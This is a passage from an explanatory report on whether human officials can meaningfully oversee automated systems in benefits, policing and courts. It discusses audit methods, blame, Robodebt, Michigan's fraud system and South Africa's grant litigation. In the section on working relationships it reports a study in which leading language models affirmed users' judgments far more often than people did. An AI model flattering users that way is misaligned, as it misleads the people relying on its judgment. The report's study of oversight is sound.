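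Suppose that over three months, officials refuse 30% of claims when they see the system's recommendation and 25% when they don't. The system is causing about five extra refusals per 100 claims. The office can learn this without knowing the right answer to any claim, which makes the method useful for forecasts. To find out whether the extra refusals were right, it still has to audit claims from both groups or follow what happens to the people. The child welfare trial in Colorado followed outcomes by comparing children's hospital records.

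The Parliament Magazine article on the proposed AI Act recommended that the law require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act as passed does not require them, but agencies can still run them.

### Testing unaided skill

Withholding the AI's output in randomly chosen cases shows how officials perform as a group without it. Each official also decides five files without AI in quarterly training, and these results can be compared over time to track that person's performance.

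An office can't see a loss of skill while the system is working well. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice to give its staff. With the best automated checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors, but it stops routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The model's parameters are invented, so the results show how the problem could arise but don't predict its size.

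Gan and Gan also show how test scores can reveal over-reliance. Here d′ measures how well someone separates claims the office should pay from those it should refuse. If the official and the system have independent evidence and she uses both fully, then

d′² (together) = d′² (official alone) + d′² (system alone)

An official with a d′ of 2 and a system with a d′ of 2.5 should reach about 3.2 together. If they reach only 2.6, she is adding very little. She may be deferring to the system, or both may be relying on the same evidence, as when both read the duplicated wage records. The formula assumes that the system gives a graded score, so some of the shortfall would be expected if it gives only "pay" or "refuse". Testing the system on new files each time also shows whether it has got worse.

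Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they return, and all operators take an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules do not always ensure practice without automation. US regulators encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulators could not easily tell how often pilots did so.

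A benefits office could copy the supervised return. An official returning from six months' leave would decide 20 claims without the AI's recommendations, and a colleague would check the decisions before any letters went out.

| Test | What it identifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The catch rate for known faults, even when real errors are rare | Faults nobody has thought of |
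| Blind review | Real errors that the system and the first official both made | Errors the reviewer also makes |
| Random withholding | How the recommendations change decisions overall | Why a particular official went wrong |
| Unaided tests | Whether officials can still do the work alone | Whether they use that skill when a recommendation is on the screen |

### Can officials spot the planted files?

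Screeners sometimes recognise a fictional threat because it looks wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images, and the ratings indicated that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. The scores that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to know the images.

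This is a good reason to distrust the exact score, but the scores still predicted who would find real items. An office could also check for the problem directly by mixing 20 planted files with 20 real ones and asking officials from another office to pick out the planted ones. If they do clearly better than chance, the planted files need more work. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images first when the average score approaches 90%.

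Even convincing planted errors may differ from real ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to study this by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on fictional and actual threats. The benefits office could compare the catch rate for planted doubled wages with the rate for real ones found in blind reviews. If officials catch 70% of the planted errors and 40% of the real ones, the office should not report 70% as its catch rate.

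The office can imitate a covert test by submitting a fictional claim through the ordinary application form. The system then produces its own recommendation, so this tests the system and the official together. The office would still have to stop the payment and any messages to outsiders.

### Trust and the risk of harm

Officials may resent tests that feel like traps, but the tests don't have to be secret. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and the images still changed what people did. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that screeners thought TIP made their work more engaging. The benefits office can tell officials how often it plants errors, why, and who sees the results, without telling them which files are tests.

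Penalizing officials for their scores would do more damage. Some airports reward or punish screeners for theirs. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison of screeners required about 100 fictional threats each, provided the tests were hard enough, and that scores with consequences for individuals required an average of 214. An official who sees ten planted errors every seven weeks would need nearly three years to reach 214. In one quarter she would see about 19, and someone who catches 60% in the long run could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%. Quarterly results are therefore much more useful for judging the office than for judging an individual official.

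Withholding recommendations is harder to defend, because it affects real claimants. Officials at the benefits office currently get 15% of claims wrong without the system's recommendations and 8% wrong with them, so withholding 100 a week would cause about seven extra wrong decisions each week.

The office can avoid much of this by having officials record a decision before they see the recommendation, then showing it to them before any decision takes effect. This still measures how officials decide alone, but it doesn't give a clean comparison of final decisions with and without the system, because deciding first may change how officials use the advice. A trial that withholds the recommendation entirely is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the system helps. In such a trial, the office should leave out urgent claims, check any refusals made without the recommendation before sending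 them, and stop once the answer is clear.

### Who acts on the results

The same low catch rate can have several causes, which need different responses. The rules below are a proposal for the benefits office:

| Result | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An official misses one planted error | Immediate feedback, with no effect on her record | The software sends it automatically |
| One official keeps missing a fault after opening the right document | Practice files, then a new test | The audit team, with the official |
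| Officials catch errors in the files they open but leave many unopened | Fewer claims per official | The head of the office |
| Most officials open the file and miss the same fault | A changed screen, tried first on a random half of claims | The head of the office, after officials have tested it |
| Officials note an error but accept the recommendation | A review of targets, paperwork and penalties | The head of the office, with staff representatives |
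| Unaided scores fall across the office | More claims decided without recommendations | The audit team |
| Blind review finds that one type of recommendation is often wrong and officials rarely catch it | A pause for that type | Any official for a day, then the head of the office |

Records of which files officials opened help to distinguish lack of time from lack of skill. Suppose officials caught 38 of the 40 planted errors where they opened the payslip, and none of the 60 where they didn't. Retraining would waste money, because they can recognise the error but need more time to look for it. If they had opened all 100 payslips and caught only 38 errors, a smaller caseload alone would be unlikely to fix the problem.

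This follows the EDPS's advice to look for the root cause of a failure before blaming the operator. An exception is an official who repeatedly signs refusals without opening the case files while colleagues with the same workload read theirs. The audit team should talk to her first, and her manager may then have to treat it as a conduct issue.

Whether to pause the recommendations should depend on whether claimants would be better off without them. Suppose officials wrongly decide 20% of claims with two equal wage entries when they see the recommendation. If they get 8% wrong without it, the office should stop showing it for those claims. If they get 25% wrong without it, a pause would cause more mistakes, and the office should repair the system or give officials more time instead. When wrong refusals are leaving people without money, the head of the office should pause the recommendations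 first and compare error rates afterwards. For a high-impact use, M-25-21's duty to discontinue may leave a US federal agency no choice.

The head of the office also has to meet processing targets, which is harder with a smaller caseload or a pause. The office should therefore set its limits before the first test, and the audit team should report any breach to someone outside the office who can order a pause. That person should also approve the restart, after new blind reviews have shown that the repair worked.

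## Whether human oversight can justify using a flawed system

When reviews show that officials rarely catch a system's errors, the head of the benefits office can pause it. She may never have asked whether the office should use the system at all, because the promise that an official would check every recommendation seemed to settle that question. Green argues that governments should not accept this promise:

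1. Governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. People mostly cannot do the overseeing that these policies expect.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe without making them safer.
4. When a system causes harm, frontline staff take the blame, and the leaders who chose the system and the companies that sold it escape.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a reason to allow an algorithm.

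Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by automation. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk scores in American courts and in Allegheny County's child welfare service. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, and none defines it precisely.

Agencies that stress staff discretion use it to defend their tools. Allegheny County expected few unintended harms from its score because staff were willing to use their own judgment. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are weaker evidence that governments expect people to correct algorithms, since these restrictions may be meant to give the affected person a hearing. Newer rules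 require more than a signature, but a US agency can still follow M-25-21 without finding out whether its officials catch errors.

### Can people oversee algorithms?

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for the current evidence. Clinicians in the knee-scan study rejected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses, and Colorado's child welfare teams seem to have overridden their score mostly in the right cases. Green accepts that it is still unknown how much oversight could improve with better design and training.

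Some of the worst failures also happened in conditions where almost no one could have overseen the system well. Some Polish advisers, for example, had managers who forbade overrides. Such cases don't show what officials could do with enough time, evidence and protection.

But better conditions would not solve everything. Bail judges have full authority to override the algorithm, and about 90% of those in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green also argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This seems right for forecasts but not for facts an official can look up.

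So oversight works in some offices, but an agency cannot assume that it will work in its own. This weaker claim is enough to support Green's main proposal, which puts the burden of proof on the agency.

Green has another objection, which would apply even if officials caught every error. Someone who opposes any police use of face recognition has just as much reason to object when officers reject every wrong match. Good oversight could even make such a system harder to remove.

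### What an agency would have to show

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first write a report justifying the system. It would rule out uses that violate fundamental rights however accurate the system is, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm is reliable:

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
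| Reliable algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the planned oversight works. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials themselves, and monitoring the oversight after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

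In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) worries about the opposite problem, that the law requires a human in fields where there is good evidence that automation works. Green's table is partly compatible with this view, since Green accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when an algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion.

For the benefits office, it isn't enough to show that overrides reduce errors. The officials and the system together also have to do better than the officials would alone. If *u* is the share of claims that officials get wrong without the system, the office should use it only if

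*e* × (1 − *H*) + (1 − *e*) × *F* < *u*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false override rate. At present the left side is 8% and *u* is 15%, so the system is worth using despite its flaws. Suppose instead that 30% of recommendations were wrong and officials overrode at the same rates. Their overrides would cut errors from 300 to about 196 per 1,000 claims, but the office would make only 150 without the system. At these rates, the system stops being worth using once more than about 22% of its recommendations are wrong.

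Michigan's experience suggests that human review can help and still fall far short of justifying a flawed system. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that 93% of its accusations were wrong when nobody reviewed them, and 44% when someone did. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. If those people did no better than the earlier reviewers, 44 of every 100 accusations would still be wrong.

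Green's procedure has a drawback too, because it requires agencies to justify a new algorithm but not the human decisions it would replace. If the benefits office had waited a year for approval, it would have made 70 more wrong decisions each week of that year. The delay might still be justified to keep out systems like Michigan's, since nobody knows before testing which kind an agency has bought.

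### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into this trap when they notice that an algorithm lacks some human strength and add a person, expecting to get the strengths of both. The result can combine the weaknesses of both, such as human slowness and an algorithm's inflexibility. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide.

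They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the system together, and to decide first what the person is for. They list nine possible roles for the person: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the affected person, carrying liability, standing as proof that someone has acted, slowing the process down, keeping a job, or connecting the system with its users.

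Green's evidence is mostly about correcting errors, so oversight could fail at that and still do some good. A call from an official to explain a refusal may show the cleaner more respect than a letter, but she still has no money if the refusal is wrong. Agencies could also use the list as an excuse, claiming that officials who caught no errors were there to protect dignity. An agency should therefore state the officials' role, and how it will measure success, before launch.

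Giving reasons can mislead people as well. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They point out that a person could make a decision look more legitimate even if their reasons were inaccurate, which is close to what Green fears.

### Distrust and working relationships

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and looks for institutions that can cope with this. Democracies limit ministers' terms, ask them for reasons and let courts review what they do, so that government doesn't rely on ministers being trustworthy. Laux applies the same approach to the people who oversee AI. In the benefits office, Daniel's authority to decide refusals alone might expire each year unless he passed a test, and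 two officials might decide the riskiest claims together. Like the duty to give reasons, these checks should cover acceptances as well as overrides.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the ability to oversee AI depends on relationships among the staff who use it, between them and the developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. For example, Ruth might hear about doubled wages from a colleague and tell the developers, who could find the duplicates in the payroll data. A system that looks certain may weaken these relationships, because officials stop asking each other for advice.

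This is plausible, but Banks doesn't test whether closer relationships help officials catch more errors. The essay cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, but that concern applies more to chatbots than to risk scores. Colleagues can also pass on bad habits, such as ignoring payslips. Neither Laux's checks nor better relationships can make an unsuitable system suitable, so an agency still needs a good reason to use the system at all.

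### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

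Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers.

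Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers needed to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The detective may deserve some blame for relying on a clearly wrong match, but the people who chose to give officers such a system deserve more.

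Fair responsibility depends on what each person knew and could have done. Suppose the cleaner's payslip is in the office's records and Daniel accepts the refusal without opening it:

| Why he did not open the payslip | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| It was in a program he could not use | Whoever approved the software without giving him access |
| He spent the day's spare time on 12 full checks of other claims | Whoever set the target of 30 claims |
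| He had time and chose not to | Daniel, and any manager who knew about his habit |
| He had time, but managers hid the known fault with doubled wages | The managers, and Daniel to a lesser degree |

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating. The opposite danger is that everyone blames the system and nobody takes responsibility. A named senior official should therefore sign the decision to use the system. The office should also pay the cleaner straight away, without waiting to find out who was at fault for the refusal.

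Outsiders often lack the records needed to assign blame. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped US forces strike targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Different people would be responsible depending on the cause, and outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer could have prevented the strike without knowing what the reviewers saw and how long they had.

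### Robodebt's unlawful calculation

Robodebt is the hardest case for human oversight because the calculation itself was unlawful. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme often spread a yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

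In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato on the basis of averaging was invalid.

An official could have corrected some cases by replacing the average with the recipient's real earnings, if she still had her payslips. If there was no other evidence, the lawful decision was to raise no debt. Doing this for every debt that rested on averaging alone would have shut down much of the scheme, which caseworkers had no authority to do.

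Testing the officials with planted errors might not have exposed the problem either. If auditors had assumed that averaging was correct, they would have passed officials who accepted every averaged debt and failed those who rejected them all.

Someone therefore had to question the rule before the scheme began. According to the royal commission that reported in 2023, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. A published justification of the kind Green proposes might have revealed this advice, although a government that wanted the savings could have left it out. Officials' power to stop the line would have needed to cover doubts about the law as well as faults in the software.

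### South Africa's relief grant

The South African government has argued in court that human review could make up for errors in an automated system. The system checks applications for the Social Relief of Distress grant against government databases and bank records, and people who are refused can appeal to a tribunal. The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to around 8 million people.

In January 2025 the High Court found these checks unreasonable and unfair. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala explained that the databases were out of date and that the bank check treated every deposit as income. If deposits in a month exceeded R624, the applicant lost the grant, even if the money belonged to someone else. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) adds that a deposit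 could be a temporary loan. Its author works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which has joined the government's appeal as a friend of the court. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* reports the centre's argument that automation without safeguards can unfairly limit people's rights.

The government argued that appeals would correct wrong refusals. But the rules did not let people submit new evidence on appeal, so someone who had held money for a relative could not prove it. The government conceded that the process was too narrow and offered a full rehearing. Twala replied that the delay would still harm applicants.

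A full rehearing would also take a lot of work. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. At the benefits office's figure of 24 minutes a claim, rehearing those cases would take about 1,000 officials a full year.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the applicants, 99% of appeals fail. That rate does not show that the refusals were right, because a tribunal that sees only the original evidence will usually reach the same result.

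The government has a serious argument about cost. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury called the bank check the most reliable way to keep out people who don't qualify, and warned that expanding the grant as the court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Twala agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these safeguards served to keep numbers down. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, a gap that individual overrides could not have closed.

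Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the bank check gives the right answer for many people. Officials who could ask about a deposit before refusing the grant could therefore correct real mistakes, if there were enough of them. The High Court's reasoning may not stand. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

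### When frequent intervention is a reason not to deploy

The EDPS does not consider human oversight enough when a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. In its checklist, it treats this need as a sign of poor design and advises against using the system until someone has dealt with the risks. This rule would exclude Michigan's fraud system and probably Detroit's face recognition.

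The EDPS doesn't define "frequent". The benefits office has to override the system on 10% of claims, which might qualify as frequent, but it is still better off with the system than without it. The frequency of errors also doesn't measure how serious they are. A system that made small mistakes in 10% of payments could be tolerable, while one that led police to arrest the wrong person in 1% of cases would not be.

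Some tools are useful even though people have to reject most of their outputs. If a system marks 100 messages as urgent and 20 come from people in danger, staff will have to dismiss the other 80. That may be worthwhile if they have time to read all 100 and each false alarm takes only a few minutes. The same proportion of false alarms would be indefensible if each flag stopped someone's benefit.

The hardest problem is that the override rate shows how often officials intervene, but not how often they needed to. If the office judged the system by this rate, the office would be more likely to withdraw it where officials were catching its mistakes than where they were missing them. Robodebt could easily have passed this test, because most staff who followed their instructions had no reason to intervene.

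An office could avoid this by running the system on old claims before launch and comparing its recommendations with decisions people had made from the full evidence. Lawyers would check the rule itself. The office would set a separate limit for each kind of error, much lower for wrong refusals than for small overpayments. It would also have to use the share of errors its officials caught in tests at their normal workload, because an assumed share of 90% could justify almost any system.
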